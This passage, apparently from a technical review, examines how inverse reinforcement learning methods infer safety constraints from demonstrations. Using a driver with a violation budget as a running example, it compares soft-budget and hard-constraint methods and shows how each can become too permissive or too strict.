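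They set the threshold in two ways. For a single task, it is the demonstrator's expected cost under the current cost function, recalculated in each round. They prove that, with enough rounds, one of the learned cost functions produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and has a true cost at most slightly higher. This is a good guarantee for imitation, but if the demonstrator doesn't use the whole budget, the threshold will be stricter than the demonstrator's actual limit.

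For several tasks, the method sets the threshold to zero and considers only cost functions that give every demonstrator an expected cost of at most zero. Costs can be negative, so this can still represent a positive budget. For example, the shifted costs could be 0.7 for the fast and middle roads and −0.3 for the slow one. But if an analyst allowed only non-negative costs, anything any demonstrator did would have to cost zero, and the budget would become a ban on everything else.

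The paper reports that the method recovered the true constraints in some simulated control tasks when the choice of cost functions was restricted. With neural networks, it matched the demonstrators' safety and reward. An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), also combined tasks with known objectives, but it treated any trajectory better than the demonstrated one as unsafe. This makes sense only for hard constraints.

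Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what the demonstrators did, so it may do badly on a new task. The objection is fair when the features are full occupancy measures. In the gridworlds, CoCoRL did exactly as well as picking the best demonstrator for the new reward, as long as the dynamics stayed the same. The objection is less fair when there are few features, as with the car that learned to go straight. CoCoRL is the safer choice if nobody knows the rewards, but Kim and colleagues' method can permit more behavior if the rewards are known and we have a good idea of what the cost function looks like.

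### New dynamics and new thresholds

A cost function that explains behaviour in one environment may fail in another. In the junction example, two cost functions were equivalent, one with the cost on choosing the fast road and the other with the cost on driving along it. Suppose roadworks now divert half the drivers who choose the fast road onto the slow one. With a budget of 0.3, the first cost function still lets the driver choose the fast road on 30% of days, but the second allows 60%.

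Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. They prove that, for demonstrators with entropy-regularized policies, a learned reward carries over to all nearby dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if the demonstrations determine it up to a constant. Reward shaping that leaves behavior unchanged under the original dynamics can alter it under new ones, because the shaping term depends on where each action leads. An active constraint adds another ambiguity, because the learned reward may overvalue what the constraint forbids, and the error appears once the threshold is loosened.

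A 2023 experiment tested this on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, using the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure instead of recorded demonstrations. The table shows how far the learned policies fell short of the best value of reward plus entropy, which can't exceed about 1.9.

| Learner's constraints | Cells that could have a reward | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
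|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 on the edge | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Known | All 36 | Almost 0 | 0.002 |
| Ignored | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignored | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Restricting rewards to the 20 edge cells meets the paper's condition for exact identification, but that result assumes the learner knows the constraints, so it applies only to the first learner. The last learner did nearly as well as the demonstrator under the original limits but worst of all without them, so good performance under the limits did not predict good performance once they were removed.

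The same reasoning suggests that an unknown cost function can transfer to arbitrary nearby dynamics only if it is identified up to scale and a constant, with the budget adjusted to match. If only the rewards change, identifying it up to shaping is enough.

New thresholds raise an extra problem when the costs are unknown, because a threshold's meaning depends on the costs. If the fast road costs 1 and the slow road 0, an instruction to halve the budget clearly means that the driver should take the fast road on 15% of days. If the learned costs are 0.7 and −0.3 with a budget of zero, halving the budget changes nothing. The instruction would have to refer to something observable, such as the share of fast trips.

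Demonstrations under different dynamics can help. A driver who chooses the fast road on 60% of days during the roadworks shows that the harm comes from driving along it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proposes learning a constraint under each set of dynamics and taking the minimum of the results, so that only states unsafe under all of them remain forbidden. This is sensible for hard constraints, but separately learned soft costs may have different units, in which case their minimum would mean little. Fitting a single cost function and budget to all the demonstrations together seems better.

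### Folding the constraint into the reward

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth question whether constraint inference has to solve a CMDP. Kim and colleagues' method for one task searches over a cost function c, a penalty weight λ and a policy. If every positive multiple of a permitted cost function is also permitted, searching over λ is unnecessary because scaling c has the same effect. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the product λc as a correction to the known reward.

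This removes one of three nested optimisations, along with the oscillating multiplier. On five simulated robots, the simpler method with a few refinements earned more reward before the first violation than a standard method with a Lagrange multiplier, and generally violated the constraints less often. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and the results varied a lot between runs. One refinement pushes the learned cost of everything in the demonstrations towards zero, on the assumption that they contain no violations, which would be a mistake for a demonstrator who uses a budget.

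Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches mathematically. Their bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a separate cost function than for a reward correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. But both are upper bounds for one way of sampling, so they don't prove that learning a cost function takes that much more data. The analysis of cost functions also requires every action the demonstrator takes in a given state to have the same expected cost, so it doesn't cover a driver who sometimes takes a harmful road and sometimes a harmless one.

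The two papers disagree about transfer. Yue and colleagues show that a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out a reward correction and make the resulting policy unsafe, while a learned cost function still protects the critical regions that the two environments share. Hugessen and colleagues had already argued that a reward correction loses nothing in transfer, because it is a cost function up to scale and a new task can use it as a constraint with a new multiplier.

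Both can be right about the driver, depending on whether the analyst subtracts the learned correction from the rewards or uses it as a constraint. The correction learned from the original job is a penalty of 4.85 per fast trip. Subtracting it from the doubled rewards produces the driver who takes the fast road on 96% of days. Using it as a constraint requires a threshold, which Hugessen and colleagues don't specify. The natural choice is the demonstrator's average penalty, 0.3 × 4.85, or about 1.46. With this limit, a CMDP solver would raise the penalty's multiplier from 1 to about 1.8 in the doubled job and keep the driver on the fast road on 30% of days.

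So the simpler training method still allows transfer to new rewards, as long as the analyst saves that one extra number and the budget was active. Saving the number also makes penalties from different jobs comparable. The doubled job on its own would give a penalty of 8.85 and an average of 2.66. Dividing each penalty by its average gives the same constraint in both jobs, with a cost of 3.3 per fast trip and a budget of 1.

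## Fitting a hard-constraint model to demonstrators who accept violations

Most methods for inferring constraints assume that the demonstrator never breaks the rule. The driver with a budget of 0.3 takes the fast road on 30 days in 100, and every one of those trips is inconsistent with a ban on that road. A hard-constraint method can either drop the ban and predict far too many fast trips, or keep the ban and treat the observed fast trips as errors.

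### Choosing what to forbid

Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts with a model of an agent that has no constraints. If transitions are deterministic, this model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). Forbidding a state, an action or a feature removes every trajectory that contains it. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of m, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. The constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstration.

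If the method could forbid any combination of states and actions, it would always forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. To avoid this, it adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next one would hardly improve the fit. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a trajectory's frequency in the demonstrations and its probability under the model, so zero is a perfect match. In their main results, Scobee and Sastry stopped once a new constraint would lower the divergence by 0.1 or less. Choosing constraints greedily doesn't always give the best set, but i constraints chosen this way remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never less than 63%.

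The method does well when there is something that no demonstrator will do. In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and had learned the reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. The method forbade enough squares in the middle to make crossing the obstacle unlikely, along with three squares that weren't part of it. But if even one volunteer had stepped across the middle, the method could not have forbidden any square on that person's path.

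The driver with three roads shows how this method handles a soft constraint. The fast and middle roads both have a cost of 1, and the driver takes the fast road on 30% of days, the slow road on 70% and the middle road never. At temperature 1, the unconstrained model predicts 87% fast, 12% middle and under 2% slow. The method can't forbid the fast road, because the driver has used it, but forbidding the middle road lowers the divergence by 0.12, just enough for the method to add this constraint. It therefore bans the middle road, which is no more harmful than the fast one, and predicts that the driver will take the fast road on 98% of days.

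### Limits on the risk of each move

When moves can fail, a careful demonstrator may end up in a bad state by accident. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapt the greedy method to this case. They use causal entropy and keep absolute bans on actions, but replace the ban on a state s with a limit ψ(s) on the probability that any single move leads there. Setting ψ(s) = 0 forbids any move that could reach s, and setting ψ(s) = 1 removes the restriction.

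Tightening the limit never makes the demonstrations less probable, as long as it doesn't exclude any of them. The method therefore sets ψ(s) to the highest risk of reaching s that any demonstrator took, unless that would leave some state with no permitted action. McPherson and colleagues conclude that their algorithm learns the demonstrators' risk tolerance as well as their constraints.

This tolerance covers accidents but not deliberate violations. In the paper's gridworld, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise in one of the seven other directions. Walking past a bad square carries about a 1.4% risk of slipping into it, which the method can allow for. But suppose a demonstrator deliberately enters the square on one run in 20. That choice had a 90% chance of reaching the square, so ψ must be at least 0.9, which permits all other deliberate entries too. New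 demonstrations can raise ψ but never lower it.

The test of the method used 100 simulated demonstrations and set every limit, true or candidate, to 0.25. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct, and the sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited. This is decent evidence that the method finds the right squares, but no evidence about whether it can estimate ψ, because the researchers fixed ψ in advance.

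### A neural network with a very small budget

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to continuous tasks, which have too many states to consider one by one. A neural network outputs a number φ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for how far action a is allowed in state s, and the cost is 1 − φ. Training raises φ for actions the demonstrators take more often than the learner and lowers it for actions the learner takes more often. An extra term pushes φ towards 1 to keep the number of constraints small.

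The policy step solves a CMDP with this cost. For a hard constraint the budget should be zero, but the network's outputs never quite reach 1, so every policy has some cost and would exceed that budget. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe using a very small positive budget, although their table of settings lists it as 0.0. With a budget of exactly zero, the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising throughout training, and the agent's strictness would depend on how fast it rose and when training stopped.

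With a small budget, a method for hard constraints could in principle imitate the driver with two roads, who accepts violations, while rating the fast road as 97% allowed. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the slow road's φ is almost exactly 1. If the fast road's cost is 0.01/0.3, or about 0.033, the learner takes that road on 30% of days. This matches the driver, so training would leave φ unchanged, apart from the effect of the extra term.

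This balance is sensitive to the cost the network assigns to the fast road. If that cost drops from 0.033 to 0.01, the learner takes the road every day. If it rises to 0.1, the learner takes the road on 10% of days, and at 0.5, on 2%. The same method can therefore be too permissive on one task and too strict on another.

The method works well when the demonstrators obey a hard rule. Anwar and colleagues trained simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to go far backwards. Their method matched the demonstrators' performance with few violations, both in this test and in a gridworld where an unconstrained agent collected rewards by stepping back and forth on one tile instead of going around the track.

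### When the model becomes too permissive

The greedy method can't forbid any action that appears in the demonstrations, so more data can only shorten the list of possible bans. Suppose a demonstrator uses a penalized action on 5% of runs, independently. The chance that n runs contain no example of it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 runs, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. If there are 20 such actions, the method can still forbid about 12 of them after 10 runs, but after 100 runs it can most likely forbid none.

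More data helps when the demonstrator never breaks the rule, because it removes mistaken bans and leaves the true ones. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, false positives became rarer as demonstrations accumulated. But when the demonstrator has a violation budget, more data removes true bans as well. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a violation in the data may lead to a less restrictive set of constraints, and they leave a softer version to future work.

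Once the ban is gone, something else has to explain why the driver avoids the fast road on most days. At temperature 1, an unconstrained driver would take it on 98% of days. An analyst could fit the temperature as well, but because the fast road has the higher reward, the model predicts it on more than half of all days at any finite temperature. The prediction falls toward 50% as the temperature goes to infinity, which is as close as it can get to the observed 30%. The best fit therefore describes a driver who carefully keeps to a budget as indifferent between the roads.

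The table compares the explanations for a record of 30 fast trips in 100 days. The last column shows how many times less probable that record is under each explanation than under the best fit.

| Explanation | Predicted share of fast trips | Less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the fast road | 0% | Infinite |
| No ban, temperature 1 | 98% | 10⁹⁶ |
| No ban, fitted temperature | 50% | 3,700 |
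| Ban, with lapses on 5% of days | 5% | 10¹⁴ |
| Budget of 0.3, or penalty of 4.85 at temperature 1 | 30% | 1 |

An agent that copied the second row would have an expected cost of 0.98 a day, more than three times what the driver tolerates.

### When the model becomes too strict

A natural fix is to allow for lapses, as in the fourth row, by assuming that the driver obeys a ban but slips up on 5% of days. The ban then makes the record about 10⁸² times more probable than no ban at temperature 1 does, so the analyst forbids the fast road. The analyst would do the same for any driver who takes the fast road on fewer than 57% of days, so drivers with budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would all get the same ban.

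If the analyst fits the lapse rate too, it comes out at 30% and the fit is perfect. But an agent using this model would try to avoid the driver's supposed mistakes, so it would take the slow road every day and earn 6 instead of 7.2. Using finite penalties in a Bayesian likelihood prevents this because, with them, the fast trips count as choices.

Cleaning the data has the same effect as assuming lapses. If someone removes the 30 fast days as failed demonstrations, the remaining 70 days support a ban very strongly. For environments where moves can fail, Scobee and Sastry similarly assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations had already left out the runs that broke a constraint. This filtering is reasonable for a training set of successes, but it discards the runs that could reveal a budget.

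A hard constraint can also leave no feasible policy. In the gridworld where some starting squares count as violations, forbidding those squares would rule out every policy, since some trips begin on them. A method that imposes a hard constraint there must either treat those squares as safe or keep raising its penalty for a violation that no policy can avoid.

### Soft and hard methods side by side

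Gaurav and colleagues compared their fixed-budget method with Anwar and colleagues' neural hard-constraint method, whose budget was zero throughout. The demonstrators had trained under a positive budget. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs, and lower is better for both measures.

| Task | Cost error: hard | Cost error: soft | Behaviour dissimilarity: hard | Behaviour dissimilarity: soft |
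|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld A | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 1.73 ± 0.47 | 0.36 ± 0.10 |
| Gridworld B | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 2.15 ± 0.92 | 1.26 ± 0.62 |
| CartPole, keep to the right | 0.21 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 12.32 ± 0.48 | 1.63 ± 0.89 |
| CartPole, stay near the middle | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 13.21 ± 1.81 | 3.04 ± 1.93 |
| Ant | 0.41 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 9.50 ± 2.84 | 6.84 ± 1.29 |
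| HalfCheetah | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.05 ± 0.00 | 7.50 ± 4.97 | 10.16 ± 7.49 |

The soft method had lower cost error on all six tasks and matched behaviour better on five. Squared error has no sign, so these numbers don't directly show whether the hard method forbade too much or too little.

For some tasks, the hard method's error can be compared with that of a cost function that is zero everywhere. The error for Ant covers 101 positions, of which 40 are forbidden, so a zero cost function would have an error of 0.40. The hard method's error was 0.41 with almost no variation between runs, which looks very much like a constraint that permits nearly everything. On the second CartPole task, 30 of the 98 combinations of position and action are forbidden, so a zero cost function would have an error of 0.31. The hard method's error of 0.27 is only slightly better. Other cost functions could have the same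 errors, but an over-permissive fit would produce results like these.

In the first CartPole task, by contrast, Gaurav and colleagues report that the hard method found roughly the right cost function, but its behaviour was nothing like the demonstrators'. The cart may start in the costly region and needs time to leave it, so with the true costs no policy can meet a budget of zero. A multiplier that kept rising would push the agent to leave the region even if the pole fell over. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the budget caused the over-strictness, not the cost function.

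On HalfCheetah, the hard method matched the demonstrators' behaviour better despite its much larger cost error, but its advantage was small compared with the variation between runs. Gaurav and colleagues attribute the better match to the policy step, since the hard method's agent spent less time near or behind the start and more time well ahead of it. A wrong cost function can do little harm in a task like this, because a robot that has learned to run forwards never comes near the boundary, and almost any cost that discourages running backwards is enough. Gaurav also notes that longer training would have produced demonstrators that ran further, so part of the score reflects how closely two partly trained robots resemble each other.

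### How fair the comparison was

The soft method received the demonstrators' budget, β, as an input, and the hard method received a budget of zero. That is partly the point of the experiment, but it means the results reflect differences in both budget and algorithm. Running the hard method with β would have separated the two effects, since its policy step accepts any budget, but the published experiments don't include that run.

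Results from a third method suggest that the budget doesn't fully explain the difference between the soft and hard methods. This method turns a classifier's output into a penalty and has no budget. On the first CartPole task, its behaviour dissimilarity was 1.80, close to the soft method's 1.63 and far below the hard method's 12.32. On the second gridworld, it scored 1.29, almost the same as the soft method.

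The hard method's settings may also have hurt its results. For the two robots, Anwar and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for the constraint network, and rates of 0.1 (HalfCheetah) and 1 (Ant) for the multiplier. Gaurav and colleagues list 0.0005 for the network and 0.01 for the multiplier, partly because they wanted both methods to share as many settings as possible. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, the Ant's multiplier could easily rise too slowly to enforce the constraint. Gaurav and colleagues also moved the boundary from −3 to −1, which makes the task harder. They acknowledge that the hard method may have needed more tuning for individual tasks, while they tuned their own method's budget for CartPole and the robots.

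It is also unclear how often the demonstrators broke the rule, because the results tables don't give their violation rate. If the gridworld demonstrators avoided every costly square, as the budget of 0.99 was meant to ensure, they were obeying a hard constraint, and the hard method's errors can't come from wrongly assuming one. Without the violation rate, the gridworld results are weak evidence about soft constraints in particular.

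A better test would keep the task and both algorithms the same and raise the demonstrators' budget from zero. If the hard method did well at zero and got steadily worse as the budget grew, the misfit would be the obvious explanation.

### Following distances and lane changes

The two highway tasks use recordings of real drivers, whose true constraints nobody knows. For HighD, Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 trajectories to learn how the required centre-to-centre gap to the car in front depends on speed.

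| Speed | Soft method | Hard method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 60–80 m | 60–80 m |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 125–150 m | 160–180 m |

The methods agree at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the hard method requires a gap about 30 m larger. It also assigns high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers were in, and to some very large gaps that can hardly be dangerous. This over-strict failure is possible because, when a network's outputs are never exactly zero, an observed violation lowers the likelihood without making it zero. The network can therefore forbid behavior that appears in the demonstrations, which the greedy method cannot do.

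Gaurav and colleagues suggest that their method avoids this because its cost step explicitly keeps the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. That seems right, but the budget for this task was only 0.1, a tenth of the cost of one fully forbidden step, so the soft method was also learning something close to a hard constraint. The comparison mostly shows the value of enforcing a limit on the demonstrators' cost, and is weaker evidence about the effect of tolerating violations.

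The ExiD task was to learn which sideways speeds are acceptable at each distance from the target lane, using about 1,000 recorded lane changes with no other vehicles nearby. A sensible constraint would forbid moving away from the target lane, and the soft method's cost function roughly did this. It required the car to move towards the lane at 1 m/s or more from 10 m away, but allowed any sideways speed at 2.5 m. The classifier method produced another over-strict fit, a blurred constraint that forbade much of the recorded driving. The hard method found no reasonable constraint in 32 hours of training, while the soft method took under two and a half hours. With no true costs for comparison, the researchers could judge these results only by looking at maps of the learned costs. Because the hard method learned nothing sensible, its result doesn't show which way the hard model errs.

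### Hard constraints in recent methods

Many methods from 2025 and 2026 still assume hard constraints, including *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* and the method of Zhang, Chou and Chiu. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also assumes them, but it could fail less obviously because it first groups the demonstrations by preference. From the driver's 100 days, it might well infer that there are two drivers, one who prefers the fast road and one who prefers the slow road, and no constraint.

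Gaurav's method for chance constraints and the preference-based method of Li, Ruan and Geng are exceptions, but the first requires a value for δ and the second requires people to compare and label trajectories. For someone with only recordings, a hard-constraint method may still be the easiest to find, so it is worth checking whether that method fits.

### Detecting the misfit

The simplest check is whether an agent trained under the inferred constraint earns about as much reward as the demonstrators did. In the two-road example, the driver earns 7.2 a day, while an agent trained without the ban earns about 9.9 and one trained with it earns 6. A much higher reward suggests that the model is too permissive, and a much lower one suggests that it is too strict. Poor training can also lower the agent's reward, and careless demonstrators can make a correct model look permissive, so a gap is worth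 investigating but doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

Violation counts alone may not reveal that a learned constraint is too strict. Anwar and colleagues transferred constraints learned on the ant robot to a point robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. With the constraints from the two competing methods, the new agents never violated the true constraint, but they earned even less reward than agents trained with no constraint. Anwar and colleagues concluded that those learned constraints were too strict.

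The divergence left when the greedy method stops is a second warning sign. The method already calculates it, but the stopping rule depends only on how much the next constraint would improve the divergence. For the driver with two roads, no permitted constraint improves the fit, so the method stops at once with a divergence of 2.2. A large remainder means that the model can't explain the behaviour with any permitted constraint. Fitting the temperature would shrink the remainder to 0.08, which is below a threshold of 0.1. But a driver who chose at random would have a probability of only about 0.00004 of taking the fast road on 30 or fewer days in 100. Analysts should therefore judge the remainder against the amount of data, not a fixed threshold.

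Adding the demonstrations gradually can also help reveal that a constraint is not hard. A driver who uses the fast road on 5% of days has a 60% chance of avoiding it for the first ten days. At temperature 1, those ten days favor a ban over no ban by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. If the driver then takes the fast road on day 11, the hard-constraint model gives the ban zero probability. Even when the true constraint is hard, the model may infer weakly supported bans and later drop them, but one more demonstration should not overturn a ban with such strong support. If it does, the most likely cause is the assumption that bans are absolute.

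For neural methods, the analyst can fit the constraint to half of the demonstrations and count how many of the others violate it. Gaurav and colleagues similarly tracked the share of demonstrations that satisfied the current constraint during training. For a true hard constraint, this share should be close to 100%. If it is much lower, the constraint forbids things that the demonstrators regularly do. The check doesn't detect constraints that are too permissive, since demonstrations easily satisfy them.

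None of these checks will catch every misfit in a single task. A driver with a budget of 0.7 takes the fast road on 70% of days, and a model with no constraint and a temperature of 4.7 predicts the same rate. The rewards match, the divergence is zero, and no demonstration breaks a ban because the model has none. Doubling the rewards would reveal the difference, because the model would then predict 84% while the driver stayed at 70%.
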